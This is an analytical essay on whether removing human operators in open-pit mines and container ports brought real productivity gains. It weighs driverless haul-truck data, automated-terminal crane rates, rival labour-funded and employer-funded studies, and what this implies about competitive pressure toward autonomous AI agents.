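# Why mines and ports removed human operators, and what this implies for pressure toward autonomous AI agents

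## What was automated in mines and ports, and how productivity is measured

Open-pit mines and container ports both move heavy loads with large machines on private ground, and both now run some of those machines without drivers. Mining companies have used driverless haul trucks commercially since 2008. Port companies started in 1993, with a terminal that opened in Rotterdam. An *operator* here is the person who drives or directly controls one machine. *Operator removal* means running the machine without an operator, although people still supervise it, maintain it and plan its work.

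Mines and ports are relevant to AI because firms there have already had to decide whether to take people out of direct control. A common argument is that competition will push firms toward autonomous AI agents (software systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks without a person approving each step) because firms that use them will get more done. Automation in mines and ports may be an early example of this. Alternatively, companies may have removed operators mostly to save on wages, avoid staffing remote sites, reduce unions' bargaining power and make output more regular, with only a small or unclear gain in productivity. Testing this second explanation requires knowing which tasks the machines took over and which of several quantities people mean by "productivity".

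### The haul cycle in an open-pit mine

A haul truck repeats four steps. An excavator or loader fills it, it drives out of the pit, it dumps ore for processing or waste rock on a heap, and it returns empty. Autonomous haulage removes the driver for the whole cycle, but there is still an operator in the excavator.

BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes a visit to Greater Nammuldi, a Rio Tinto iron ore mine in the Pilbara region of Western Australia, where more than 50 such trucks work inside a gated zone. According to Rio Tinto's web page *Automation*, the trucks follow pre-defined GPS courses along haul roads and through intersections, while a supervisory system tracks the position, speed and direction of every vehicle. A staffed vehicle may enter the zone only if it has high-accuracy GPS and a controller has confirmed by radio that it appears on the system. The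 software then draws a virtual bubble around the vehicle, and trucks slow or stop when they come near it. Lasers and radars on the trucks detect obstacles that are not on the map, such as a rock that has fallen off the truck in front. The trucks can be oversensitive, and the reporter saw a couple of them stopped by a rough road.

About 400 people still worked on site at any one time. Excavators, loaders, dozers and most of the water carts that keep the dust down still had operators, and a handful of manually driven trucks worked in a separate part of the mine. The controllers worked in Perth, about 1,500 km away, with roughly one controller for every 25 trucks.

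### A container's path from ship to gate

When an imported container arrives, the first step is still manual, because people do the lashing and securing on board. A quay crane then lifts the container ashore. In their online textbook on port economics, Rodrigue, Notteboom and Pallis put the crane's pace at about one move every two minutes, so the vehicles that carry containers away have to keep up with that. The container lands on the apron, the strip of ground beneath the crane, and a driver takes it to the yard with a terminal tractor or a straddle carrier, a tall machine that grips the container between its legs. In a fully automated terminal, a driverless vehicle does this instead.

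In the yard, a stacking crane puts the container into a block of stacked containers, where it usually waits three to five days. Automated blocks typically stand at right angles to the quay. Vehicles bringing containers from the ship stop at one end, road trucks stop at the other, and the crane carries containers between them, which keeps traffic out of the stack and allows denser storage. When the road truck arrives, the crane lowers the container onto it. A worker in a control room may guide the last few inches, according to *U.S. Ports Have Adopted Some Automation Technologies and Report Varied Effects* (2024), a study by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. At the gate, cameras and radio tags record the truck and the container. Some terminals still employ clerks there to check what the cameras captured.

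The usual labels for terminals depend on how far along this path the operators have gone:

| Step | Conventional | Semi-automated | Fully automated | "Completely" automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lashing on the ship | people | people | people | people |
| Quay crane | operator | operator | operator | remote operator or automatic control |
| Quay to yard | driver | driver | no operator | no operator |
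| Yard stacking | operator | no operator | no operator | no operator |

The term "fully automated" therefore overstates the automation at a terminal where people still work the quay cranes and the ship. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, used the term more strictly in a 2021 report. According to the shipping magazine Hansa's summary, the Forum found that no terminal was fully automated and that none had completely automated its quay cranes.

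### Removing the operator, moving the operator, and giving the operator a better machine

Neil Davidson, an analyst at the shipping consultancy Drewry, complained in Port Technology's *Cutting-Edge Automation* (2016) that the word "automation" means different things to different people. He distinguished between robotic control of equipment, remote driving, the automation of paperwork, and plain technology such as a device that stops a crane's load from swaying.

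Remote operation is the easiest to confuse with operator removal, because nobody is near the machine even though it still has an operator. *Rock-Breaker Automation*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a machine for breaking oversized rocks at Rio Tinto's West Angelas mine, which an operator controlled from Perth, more than 1,000 km away. A quay crane run from a desk also has an operator. Notteboom, Pallis and Rodrigue point out in their chapter on terminal automation that one remote operator may handle several cranes. The employer then needs fewer operators, which can make the distinction less clear. A workable test is whether a person steers the machine in normal running. By this test, the 25 trucks watched by the controller in Perth have no operator, because the controller doesn't steer them.

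Ordinary mechanisation gives operators bigger or faster machines but still needs them to run the machines. If a mine replaces 150-tonne trucks with 300-tonne trucks, each driver can move up to twice as much rock in an hour. A rise in output per worker is therefore not, by itself, evidence of automation.

Process automation (electronic gates, yard planning software) is widespread and is a poor indicator of whether operators have been removed. When GAO compared the ten largest US container ports with ten large foreign ones, all twenty had automated gates in at least one terminal. Four of the US ports and nine of the foreign ports had automated yard cranes. Six of the foreign ports had remotely operated quay cranes, but none of the US ports did.

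### Chronology and present scale

The truck maker Komatsu began a trial at a copper mine of Codelco, the Chilean state company, in 2005 and made the first commercial deployment there in January 2008, according to *Komatsu celebrates decade of autonomous operation*. Rio Tinto began testing automation in December 2008 at a Pilbara site called A-Pit, Taipei Times (2010) reported. The trial's first five trucks carried only waste rock at West Angelas, and the company had them haul ore only after moving them to another mine, Yandicoogina, according to iTnews' *Rio Tinto prepares mine for driverless trucks*.

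Little else was automated for a decade. *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025) attributes this to high capital costs, poor connectivity and doubts about the return on investment, and reports that by 2020 less than 1% of key mobile mining equipment was autonomous, ready for autonomy or remotely controlled. By November 2025 the share was 4.2%. Some fleets are far more automated. *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (Evans) reports that more than 90% of Rio Tinto's Pilbara trucks are now autonomous, and the Roy Hill iron ore mine finished converting all 78 of its trucks in late 2025.

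The worldwide truck counts come from one data firm, GlobalData. It counted nearly 1,600 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in May 2023 (reported in S&P Global, 2023) and 2,080 a year later (*Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, July 2024*, 2024). The count in the July 2025 edition was 3,832, the source of the often-quoted "more than 3,800". The latest count, for July 2026, is 5,684 (*Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026*, 2026).

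These totals include trucks that are only "autonomous-ready", which may well have a driver in the cab today. The recent growth is also nearly all in China. Mining Technology reported that China had 562 of the trucks in July 2024 and 2,090 a year later, and China now has 3,843. Subtracting those from the totals leaves 1,518, 1,742 and 1,841 trucks in the rest of the world, so the fleet outside China grew by about 6% in the last twelve months. Most of the published evidence on why firms adopted these trucks comes from Australia, but most adoption no longer happens there.

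Ports started automating earlier than mines but moved more slowly. After the Rotterdam terminal of 1993, only seven more automated terminals were running when the 2008–09 financial crisis arrived, and the main push came after 2012 (Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis, *Container Terminal Automation*, 2023). Automated cargo equipment reached the Port of Los Angeles in 2014 (UCLA Labor Center, *Automation and Dockwork Report*, 2023). An earlier report, *Container Terminal Automation* (Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis, 2022), listed 63 automated terminals as of January 2022.

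*Automated Container Terminals, 2025*, a page of the online textbook *Port Economics, Management and Policy*, lists 76 automated terminals for 2025, about 50 of them semi-automated. The 76 make up 9% of some 850 main terminals. Their share of land area is higher, at nearly 15%, because automated terminals tend to be large. In 2022 there were 63 automated terminals, under 5% of the world total, but that percentage was based on a list of 1,300 terminals, so the rise to 9% largely reflects the shorter list. The number of automated terminals rose by 13, or about a fifth. The starting figure also depends on the source, since the International Transport Forum found only 53 in 2021.

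### Five measures that people call productivity

*Labour productivity* is output per hour of human work. For ports, Notteboom and colleagues measure it as containers handled per dock worker per unit of time. Automation adds technicians, software staff and controllers, sometimes in another city, and a measure that excludes their hours makes automation look more productive than it is.

*Equipment productivity* is output per machine-hour, such as crane moves per hour or tonnes per truck-hour. *Utilisation* is the share of the available hours in which a machine is working. For a truck, the two combine in a simple product:

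tonnes per year = payload × trips per hour × hours worked per year

A truck can haul more in a year by working more hours, even if its load and speed stay the same. Rio Tinto estimated that in 2018 each of its autonomous trucks worked about 700 hours more than a conventional one. If a conventional truck works 6,000 hours a year (an assumed figure), a truck that works 700 hours more hauls about 12% more rock, with tonnes per truck-hour unchanged.

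*Unit cost* is the cost per container or per tonne, with or without the cost of equipment. Whether equipment is included matters a great deal here, because removing operators means spending more on equipment and less on people.

A *productivity edge* means more output from the same total amount of labour, equipment and other inputs, so paying less for the same inputs does not count as one.

A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. A terminal with five quay cranes automates its yard and transport vehicles. Workers cost $60 an hour. Equipment costs $1,500 an hour before automation and $2,400 after.

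| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Moves per crane-hour | 30 | 24 |
| Moves per hour, five cranes | 150 | 120 |
| People on shift | 50 | 20 |
| Moves per worker-hour | 3 | 6 |
| Hours to handle a ship that needs 3,000 moves | 20 | 25 |
| Labour cost per move | $20 | $10 |
| Equipment cost per move | $10 | $20 |
| Unit cost, capital included | $30 | $30 |

The terminal's manager can correctly say that labour productivity has doubled and labour cost per container has halved, while the dockworkers' union can correctly say that the cranes are 20% slower and ships wait five hours longer. The economist Marc Levinson reports a similar pattern at real terminals. In *Automation on the Docks*, he writes that container moves per worker-hour seem to have risen in most terminals, but in many cases the time to unload and reload a ship, which is what shipping lines care about, has not fallen.

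The hypothetical terminal has not become more productive. Replacing labour with capital cut its hourly cost for people and equipment by 20%, from $4,500 to $3,600, but its output also fell by 20%, so its cost per unit of output is unchanged.

Whether automation lowers the unit cost can depend on the wage alone. The unit cost is (*wL* + *K*) / *Q*, where *w* is the hourly wage, *L* the number of people, *K* the hourly cost of equipment and *Q* the moves per hour. With the same machines and ships, automation cuts the unit cost from $40 to $35 when the wage is $90 an hour, but raises it from $20 to $25 when the wage is $30. The project breaks even at $60 and saves money only above that wage, because it uses less labour but more capital per container. A method that used less of both would save money at any wage.

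Unit cost also depends on volume. Suppose ships fill only half the planned hours and terminals pay workers only when there is a ship. At the $60 wage, unit cost rises to $40 at the manual terminal and $50 at the automated one, because the equipment costs the same whether or not it is used.

### The claim in three premises

The rival reading of mines and ports can now go into a form that evidence can hurt:

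1. Operator removal brought a small or uncertain productivity edge.
2. Firms that adopted it gained in other ways: lower labour costs, fewer people to keep at remote sites, a stronger hand against unions, more predictable operations.
3. Firms adopted it where, and because, those other gains were large.

Premise 1 would fail if sound comparisons, either before and after automation or between similar sites, showed clearly more output for the same total inputs, including equipment and new technical staff. Extra truck hours would also count against it if they bring in more than they cost. For ports, the Forum found that automated terminals are generally no more productive than conventional ones, which supports the premise. For mines, Robarts reports that companies typically cite productivity gains of 10% to 30%, which would refute the premise if the gains remain after all inputs are counted.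 Good data are scarce. GAO asked for figures on the effects of port automation and could not get them, and Knatz and colleagues note that terminals generally do not publish their productivity.

Evidence against premise 2 would show that equipment costs, technicians' salaries and compensation deals with unions cancel out the payroll savings, or that automated sites stop as often as manual ones. A firm can expect lower costs and fewer stoppages without getting them, so expectations alone are not enough to support the premise.

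Premise 3 is the hardest to test because it concerns motive. It would be doubtful if firms automated just as readily where labour was cheap, local and unorganised, or if the managers who made the decision mainly wanted higher throughput or were copying a rival. Managers' stated reasons already count against it. Rio Tinto's Pilbara managing director gives safety as the biggest reason for the driverless trucks, and managers of automated terminals also rank safety first. Safety is not among the gains in premise 2. If these managers mean what they say, the claim could be right that the productivity edge is small but wrong about the motive.

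## Whether automated container terminals are more productive

Most published estimates suggest that automated terminals are about as productive as conventional ones or somewhat less so. This supports the first premise, that removing operators brings only a small or uncertain productivity gain. However, few of these estimates are measurements, and reports of fast automated terminals in China count against the premise.

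### Managers' estimates and the break-even rule

The most quoted figures come from McKinsey's *The future of automated ports*, which presents a survey the consultancy ran in 2017. The respondents were just over 40 people, including port managers from China, Europe, the Middle East, Singapore and the United States, suppliers of automation equipment, academics and shipping company staff. They estimated that operating expenses at automated ports fall by 15% to 35%, but that productivity also falls, by 7% to 15%. The return on invested capital at some automated ports was up to one percentage point below an industry norm of about 8%, so an owner with $1 billion invested could earn $70 million a year instead of $80 million.

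The falls in expenses and productivity are respondents' judgements rather than measurements, and respondents may have had different kinds of productivity in mind. Some of them sold automation equipment and had a reason to rate it highly, which makes the low ratings a little more credible. McKinsey ran the survey just before the Port of Shanghai opened its fully automated terminal, so the answers don't reflect how that terminal performed.

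McKinsey also estimated that a newly built automated terminal justifies its higher capital cost only if its operating expenses are 25% lower than a conventional terminal's, or if its productivity is 30% higher and its operating expenses are 10% lower.

To illustrate the rule, suppose a conventional terminal handles a million containers a year, spends $100 million a year on operations and pays another $40 million a year for its capital. An automated terminal with the same productivity pays $65 million a year for capital. Assume that a more productive terminal can handle the same million containers with proportionally less equipment. With productivity 30% higher, the capital cost is then $65 million / 1.3, or $50 million. The $40 million and $65 million are hypothetical values at which both of McKinsey's conditions exactly break even, not McKinsey's own figures.

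| Terminal handling a million containers a year | Operating expenses | Capital cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | $100m | $40m | $140m |
| Automated, expenses 25% lower | $75m | $65m | $140m |
| Automated, expenses 10% lower, productivity 30% higher | $90m | $50m | $140m |
| Survey, best figures (expenses −35%, productivity −7%) | $65m | $70m | $135m |
| Survey, midpoints (expenses −25%, productivity −11%) | $75m | $73m | $148m |
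| Survey, worst figures (expenses −15%, productivity −15%) | $85m | $76m | $161m |

On the survey's figures, automation could save this terminal $5 million a year or cost it an extra $21 million. At the midpoints, automation costs it an extra $8 million a year, even with the 25% cut in operating expenses that McKinsey calls for. Because the automated terminal is slower, it needs more machines to handle its million containers, and it would have to cut operating expenses by 33% to break even. McKinsey's 25% condition does not require automated terminals to be more productive.

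Other evidence on costs suggests that the financial difference between automated and manual terminals is usually small. In late 2024 The Loadstar, a shipping news site, gave the industry's rule of thumb that building and running a fully automated terminal for 30 years costs about as much as building and running a manual one. A consultant who works on automation projects told the site that the payback had barely changed in ten years, and that such projects always run late and over budget. A few US ports and terminal operators told GAO that recovering the cost of automated equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more, by which time the equipment would be near the end of its life.

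### Reviews and interviews

The International Transport Forum's 2021 report, *Container Port Automation*, found that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones. The report's explanation, according to Hansa, is that a port's organisation, specialisation, location and size affect its performance more than automation does. Whether automation lowers total handling costs depends on local wages and on how much labour the machines replace. The few terminals that had moved quay crane operators to a remote control room had mixed results.

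*Lessons from Reality on Automated Container Terminals*, by Genís Majoral Oller and two colleagues at the transport research centre CENIT, reached a similar conclusion. The study drew on a literature review, industry interviews, a comparison of productivity rates and the World Bank's ranking of container ports. It found no evidence that automated terminals outperform manned ones, according to CIMNE's *No evidence to show automated container terminals are more productive* (2023). ECTRI's summary, *New CENIT report on Automated Container Terminals*, goes further, stating that the research and industry data point to lower productivity. The article also reports that terminals still prefer semi-automation to full automation because it gives better handling times.

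The CENIT researchers blame the technology, which they consider unready for a place as harsh and unpredictable as a port. They point out that the problems of the first automated terminal, in Rotterdam, still occur, but they expect future technology to overcome them. According to PortNews, CENIT has also criticized automation in a report written for the International Dockworkers Council and the International Transport Workers' Federation. That is a reason to check the article against other sources, but not to dismiss it.

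Most of the 34 port authorities, terminal operators and other industry bodies that GAO interviewed said that automation can increase a terminal's capacity and efficiency, but a few said that automated machines move containers more slowly. Two operators, one American and one foreign, had expected their automated equipment to be faster, but it was still slower than conventional equipment after several years.

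At the other extreme, officials at one US terminal told GAO that automation had helped to make it the most productive in the country and had doubled its capacity. GAO doesn't name the terminal, but its description of a ten-year rebuild and driverless electric vehicles matches the Long Beach Container Terminal. The same officials said that labour costs had risen, partly because the terminal was doing more business, and that automated equipment broke down more often. GAO's report defines productivity as the amount of work performed, so a terminal can count as more productive simply by growing.

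GAO's interviewees agreed more about process automation. Most said electronic gates, shared data systems and similar tools had improved performance. The best-supported gains in the interviews therefore come from automation that leaves the operators in place.

### Crane rates

Shipping lines care more about moves per crane-hour than output per worker. An executive at a global port operator told McKinsey that cranes at fully automated terminals average in the low 20s of moves an hour, while many conventional terminals reach the high 30s. Operators reported a smaller gap to Moody's, the credit rating agency, whose figures the UCLA Labor Center quotes as 25 to 30 moves an hour with automation and 30 to 40 without. Those ranges meet at 30, so a good automated terminal matches a slow conventional one. The operators who acknowledged the slower rates still thought some automation worthwhile because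 it saved labour costs and made performance steadier, which closely fits the rival explanation.

Since the quay crane usually still has an operator, the lost speed probably comes from the steps around it. If a driverless vehicle is late, the crane operator has to wait with a container in the air. McKinsey notes that an automated port, unlike a conventional one, cannot contain a problem within one step of the process. GAO's interviewees mentioned breakdowns, rain and fog that block cameras and sensors, and situations outside the machine's programmed routine. In each case, a driver on the spot might have carried on, but an automated terminal may need a person to intervene.

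Two terminals in Rotterdam allow a comparison within one company and one port. APM Terminals, part of the Maersk shipping group, ran an older site with conventional equipment and opened an automated one, Maasvlakte II, in 2015. gCaptain reported that at the opening, its chief executive promised shipping lines 40% higher productivity. According to APM Terminals (2014), the older site led Europe in the first half of 2014, with the cranes working each ship making a combined 102 moves per hour.

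The only crane rates available are records. The older site reached 37.1 moves per crane-hour on the maiden call of a 400-metre ship, then the largest afloat, according to Freight News. APM Terminals' *New record in container handling* (2022) reports a record of 33.1 for a single shift at the automated site. Seven years after opening, the automated site's best published shift was 11% slower than the older site's best published ship. Records are a poor substitute for averages, and a maiden call gets special attention. But a high rate should be easier to reach over one shift than over a whole ship, so the comparison should not be biased against the automated site, and it does not show the 40%.

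The port of Auckland introduced automation in 2016, when it had a reputation as the most productive port in Oceania. According to the UCLA Labor Center, productivity fell substantially, and the port abandoned the project in 2022. This failure is stronger evidence of how hard it is to automate a port than of how well the technology performs once mature. But an average that leaves out abandoned projects will overstate the results a port can expect if it decides to automate.

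Automation may help trucks collecting containers more than it helps ships. In FreightWaves' *Automated terminals the fastest option for trucking containers*, a marketing manager at TraPac, the partly automated terminal in Los Angeles, credits automation for some of the shortest truck turnaround times in Southern California. A yard crane can sort containers overnight so that the right one is near the gate in the morning. However, truck turnaround times don't measure how fast TraPac unloads a ship.

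### Two studies of Los Angeles and Long Beach

In 2022, as West Coast employers and dockworkers prepared for and began contract negotiations, each side paid for a study of the same two terminals, TraPac and the Long Beach Container Terminal. The employers' group, the Pacific Maritime Association, sponsored *Terminal Automation in Southern California*, by Nacht and Henry. The longshore union, the ILWU, funded *Someone Else's Ocean*, by Flaming and Burns (2022), a study from the research group Economic Roundtable. Flaming told reporters that the union had no say in the content, according to Transport Topics' *Port Automation Hurts Economy, Says Study Funded by Longshore Union*.

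| | Nacht and Henry | Flaming and Burns |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | employers' association | dockworkers' union |
| Data | records of the employers' association and the two ports, and figures from the consultancy Martin Associates | dockworkers' hours and container volumes |
| Main measures | containers per acre, containers per labour hour, growth in paid hours | labour hours per container, ratio of hours on ships to hours on the dock |
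| Main result | 44% more containers per acre than at conventional terminals; up to twice as many per labour hour; paid hours up 31.5% from 2015 to 2021, against 13.9% at conventional terminals | 572 full-time jobs eliminated a year in 2020 and 2021 |

The two studies can both be right, even though one seems to find that automation creates work and the other that it destroys work. Nacht and Henry report that the number of containers at the two terminals more than doubled while paid hours rose by 31.5%. Suppose the terminals needed 100 hours for 100 containers in 2015 and 131.5 hours for 200 containers in 2021. Labour per container then fell from one hour to about 0.66. The employers' study counts the 31.5 hours that dockworkers gained. At the 2015 rate, 200 containers would have taken 200 hours, so a study of how much work the machines replaced counts 68.5 hours lost.

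Whether dockworkers gained or lost hours depends on where the extra 100 containers came from. Flaming and Burns attribute the growth mostly to cargo diverted from other terminals in the same two ports, the UCLA Labor Center reports, and Schmidt (2022), in *Why does the U.S. lag other nations so badly in the automation*, adds that they also point to the terminals' larger size. Dockworkers as a group lost 68.5 hours if conventional terminals nearby would otherwise have handled those containers at an hour each, but local dockworkers gained 31.5 hours if the containers would have gone to another port. Nacht and Henry lean toward the second possibility because they argue that the two ports are short of space and losing cargo to rivals. Some of the growth must have come from cargo new to the two ports, because paid hours at the conventional terminals also rose.

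In both studies, the automated terminals used much less dock labour per container. Nacht and Henry write that these terminals processed containers up to twice as fast, but their graph shows containers per labour hour, which measures labour productivity rather than how fast ships are unloaded. The study's paid hours also exclude mechanics, so the true gain could be smaller.

The union-funded study also has weaknesses. Transport Topics gives the annual loss as 535,848 hours, which is only 937 hours for each of the 572 full-time jobs, or about half a normal working year. Flaming and Burns state that automated ports are 7% to 15% less productive, but this is the same range as in the McKinsey survey they cite, not a measurement of Los Angeles or Long Beach. Transport Topics repeated the range as a finding of the International Transport Forum, and the UCLA Labor Center described it as losses observed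 at ports elsewhere. All of these statements apparently go back to the opinions of about 40 people in the McKinsey survey, so they are not independent evidence.

Sceptics give too little attention to the gain per acre, since land is an input too. A port with no room to expand may value denser stacking more than a few extra crane moves. But neither study compares the savings in labour and land with the cost of the equipment. The UCLA Labor Center puts the investment at TraPac at $700 million, most of it from the Port of Los Angeles. It says the Port of Long Beach spent $1.4 billion on infrastructure at the other terminal, before the operator bought its machines. Unless these costs are counted, higher output per worker and per acre doesn't show that automated terminals are more productive overall. And because the ports paid so much of the cost, a terminal company might profit from a project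 that doesn't pay for itself overall.

### Fast automated terminals in China

The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from China. Fawcett's *Automated Container Terminals* cites an analysis by Li, Seo and Ha of China's 20 busiest ports, where automated quay cranes moved up to 39.6 containers an hour. Fawcett gives 30 moves an hour as the established optimum for a crane with a human operator.

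| Crane moves per hour | Automated | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Executive quoted by McKinsey | low 20s | high 30s at many terminals |
| Operators quoted by Moody's | 25–30 | 30–40 |
| APM Terminals, Rotterdam (records) | 33.1 | 37.1 |
| Fawcett | up to 39.6 (China) | 30 ("optimum") |

China's comparatively low wages also weaken the rival explanation. A European terminal executive who has worked on several automation projects asked The Loadstar why so many Chinese ports would automate just to reduce wages when labour there is still comparatively cheap. He said the reason was performance. China's largest automated terminal, Yangshan in Shanghai, has 130 driverless vehicles and 120 automated yard cranes, according to the UCLA Labor Center. Port executives there claim to have cut labour costs by 70%. If such a terminal also works its ships as fast as a conventional one, its labour productivity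 is much higher, without the loss of speed that McKinsey's respondents described.

It is uncertain how much we can conclude from this comparison. The 39.6 figure is a maximum, and the conventional rate is a general benchmark rather than the rate at comparable Chinese terminals. 39.6 is also about equal to good manual work, since McKinsey's executive reported rates in the high 30s for many conventional terminals. No terminal had completely automated its quay cranes by 2021, so a person may still have controlled part of each move.

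Another advantage of Chinese ports, the executive pointed out, is that they stand at the start of shipping routes, so they avoid the late ships that disrupt European terminals. A manual terminal would benefit from punctual ships too, although an automated one may benefit more. The Chinese results refute the claim that automation inevitably slows a terminal down. But to show that automated terminals are more productive, one would need the crane rates of conventional terminals in the same ports, as well as the capital costs.

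### Why terminals are hard to compare

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between terminals that are unrelated to automation, such as ship size. Suppose two terminals each use five cranes that make 30 moves an hour each, and every ship spends two more hours at the berth while crews moor it and prepare it for work. A ship that needs 3,000 moves stays 22 hours and averages 136 moves per hour at berth, while a ship that needs 600 moves stays six hours and averages 100. The terminal serving the larger ships appears 36% more productive, although the cranes and crews at both work at the same pace. Large ships also have room for more cranes. On the record-breaking call at APM's older Rotterdam site, the berth rate was 215 moves an hour at 37.1 per crane, so nearly six cranes were working on average.

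Cargo mix also matters. At a gateway port such as Los Angeles, most containers continue inland by truck or train, and a ship may unload nearly everything it carries. At a transshipment port such as Singapore, many containers move from one ship to another, and each ship exchanges only part of its load. The UCLA Labor Center regards direct comparisons between the two kinds of port as a methodological problem. Experts also disagree about which kind is better suited to automation. The Forum favours gateways because their volumes are steadier. Some of GAO's interviewees favour transshipment ports because moving a container to another ship is simpler than sending it inland. Officials in Singapore said the port's large share of transshipment was a key consideration in their decision to automate.

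A terminal's age can bias the comparison either way. A new automated terminal often has larger cranes and a better layout than an old manual one, so it would keep some of its advantage even with human drivers. The Long Beach terminal replaced two much older terminals and gained 55 acres of landfill. But new systems start slowly. McKinsey describes 3,000 to 5,000 logged incidents in a normal project, followed by months of stabilisation. More than 20 of the nearly 40 automated ports at the time had installed their equipment within the previous six years, so McKinsey's respondents were partly judging new systems. Converting a working terminal takes even longer. At Burchardkai in Hamburg, the operator needed 12 years to install 19 of 24 planned automated yard blocks, according to The Loadstar.

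Port rankings share all of these problems, and both supporters and opponents of automation can cite them. The World Bank and S&P Global Market Intelligence publish the Container Port Performance Index, which ranks ports by how long ships spend there. In the June 2024 edition, which uses 2023 data, East and Southeast Asian ports took 13 of the top 20 places and no US port reached the top 50 (Schuler, 2024, *U.S. Port Efficiency Rankings Spark Heated Debate as ILA-USMX Labor Negotiations Intensify*). Supporters can point to the Asian ports, and opponents to the 2021 index, in which, as Schmidt notes, three of the four US ports with automated terminals ranked low.

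Neither use of the index works well, because it ranks whole ports rather than individual terminals. The Port of Long Beach has five container terminals and the Port of Los Angeles has seven, most of them conventional, so each port's rank mainly reflects terminals that never automated. The 2021 figures also include the pandemic backlog, when more than 100 ships at times waited off the two ports. Apart from Rotterdam, the world's ten busiest ports in the UCLA Labor Center's list were all in Asia, and only half of those used any automated cargo-handling equipment.

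## Whether driverless haul trucks are more productive

The evidence for a productivity gain is better in mines than in ports. A driverless haul truck probably moves around 10% more rock a year than one with a driver, mainly because it works longer hours. This counts against the premise that removing operators brings only a small or uncertain gain. However, most of the figures come from companies that bought or sold the trucks, and it is unclear how much of the gain remains after the mine pays for the automation.

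### What mining companies report

In 2015, Rio Tinto reported that its driverless trucks were 12% more productive than its manned fleet and had cut load-and-haul costs by 13%, according to iTnews' *Rio Tinto IT investment unlocks cost, productivity gains*. For 2017, the company estimated that each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more than a conventional one, and that load-and-haul costs per tonne were around 15% lower. It did not say whether those costs include buying the trucks and the automation system.

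Other sources give similar or larger gains. McKinsey's *Behind the mining productivity upswing* mentions a 20% productivity improvement reported by miners in Western Australia. Pitts, in the trade magazine Skillings, gives 10% to 30% more tonnes per truck per year, the same range that Robarts found companies citing. Rio Tinto is one of the Western Australian miners, so these figures may overlap and are not three separate confirmations.

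Rio Tinto also told iTnews that its automation programme was returning three to four times the original investment. But that programme included driverless trains, automated drills and data analysis, so the trucks' share of the return is unknown.

More recent announcements mostly describe fleet size. Fortescue has 190 driverless trucks in the Pilbara, according to AusIMM's *IMARC 2025 productivity and innovation spotlight on automation*. Suncor, which mines oil sands in Canada, has almost 120 and plans to have 140. It credits them with better efficiency, less wear and lower maintenance costs, but gives no numbers for these benefits.

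Epiroc's *LinkOA delivers at scale* (2026) reports that the 78 converted trucks at Roy Hill had hauled more than 300 million tonnes in 1.2 million trips by January 2026. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) puts the total at over 500 million tonnes by November. If both totals were up to date when announced, each truck hauled about 8,300 tonnes a day between the two announcements, or 33 loads of 250 tonnes. We would need to know how much the same trucks hauled with drivers to tell whether that is an improvement.

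### How much of the gain is extra hours

Rio Tinto's 700 extra hours are 8% of the 8,760 hours in a year, but a larger percentage of the hours a conventional truck works. Pitts reports that driverless trucks now run 20 to 22 hours a day, or 7,300 to 8,030 hours a year. If conventional trucks work 700 hours less, they work 6,600 to 7,330 hours, and the gain is about 10%. These annual totals look high, because trucks also spend whole days in the workshop. If a conventional truck works 6,000 hours a year, as assumed earlier, the gain is 12%.

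Shift changes alone could explain a gain of this size. *Autonomous mining through cooperative driving and operations enabled by parallel intelligence* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examines driverless trucks at Yimin, an open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia, where human teams lost two hours a day to shift changes. That is 730 hours a year, close to Rio Tinto's figure. The match may be a coincidence, since mines organise their shifts differently. The 730 hours also exclude meals and other breaks.

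A rise of 10% to 12% in hours could explain nearly all of the 12% productivity gain that Rio Tinto reported in 2015. If so, the driverless trucks carried about the same loads at about the same pace as the manned ones, but ran for more hours. This is only a rough inference, because the two figures come from different years and the company may have meant something else by "productive".

Mines have plenty of room for such gains. McKinsey's *How digital innovation can improve mining productivity* compares industries by overall equipment effectiveness, which is roughly a machine's actual output as a share of what it would produce if it ran perfectly all the time. The average was 39% in open-pit mines and 92% in oil refineries.

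### Speed, queues and fuel at the Yimin mine

The Yimin study found a much larger gain than Rio Tinto did, partly because trips were faster. Chen and colleagues tested five trucks that each carry 220 tons, with one electric shovel and one bulldozer. A driverless truck could make up to 35 trips a day, compared with 26 for a truck with a driver. Loading time fell from 300 to 265 seconds and unloading time from 180 to 162 seconds, because the trucks did not have to be lined up by hand. The speed limit rose from 30 to 40 km/h for empty trucks and from 30 to 33 km/h for full ones.

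These numbers allow a rough estimate of where the nine extra trips came from. If a manned truck makes 26 trips in 22 hours, each trip takes 51 minutes. Loading and unloading take eight of those minutes, leaving 43 for driving and waiting.

| Change | Extra trips per truck per day |
|---|---|
| No shift changes (24 hours of work instead of 22) | 2.4 |
| Faster loading and unloading | 0.5 |
| Higher speed limits | at most 4.9 |
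| Everything else, such as less queuing | at least 1.2 |
| Total | 9 |

The estimate for speed is a maximum because it assumes that trucks spent all 43 minutes driving at the limit. At that speed, they would have travelled more than 10 km each way, which is a very long haul for a mine. *Simulating the Economics of Autonomous Haulage for Mining Trucks* (Malykhanov and Vosloo, 2024) models a realistic mine with average haul distances of 1.5 to 4.8 km. Trucks at Yimin probably spent much of the 43 minutes queuing or driving slowly, so better coordination may matter more than the table suggests.

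There are several reasons not to expect a 35% gain elsewhere. The 35 trips are a maximum, and a higher speed limit does not guarantee a higher average speed. The system also slows down by design in snow or dust. Chen and colleagues don't describe which manned trucks they used for comparison, or whether those trucks worked the same roads in the same period. Some of the researchers work for Waytous, a company that sells autonomous mining systems. The paper's introduction describes the system's efficiency only as "comparable" to that of human operators.

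The driverless trucks also used over 12% less fuel per tonne, which the study attributes mainly to scheduling that takes speed into account, but also to shorter routes and less idling. Using less fuel for the same output raises productivity if the equipment that makes it possible doesn't cost more than the fuel it saves. But a mine could probably get some of this saving by giving human drivers better routes and dispatch instructions.

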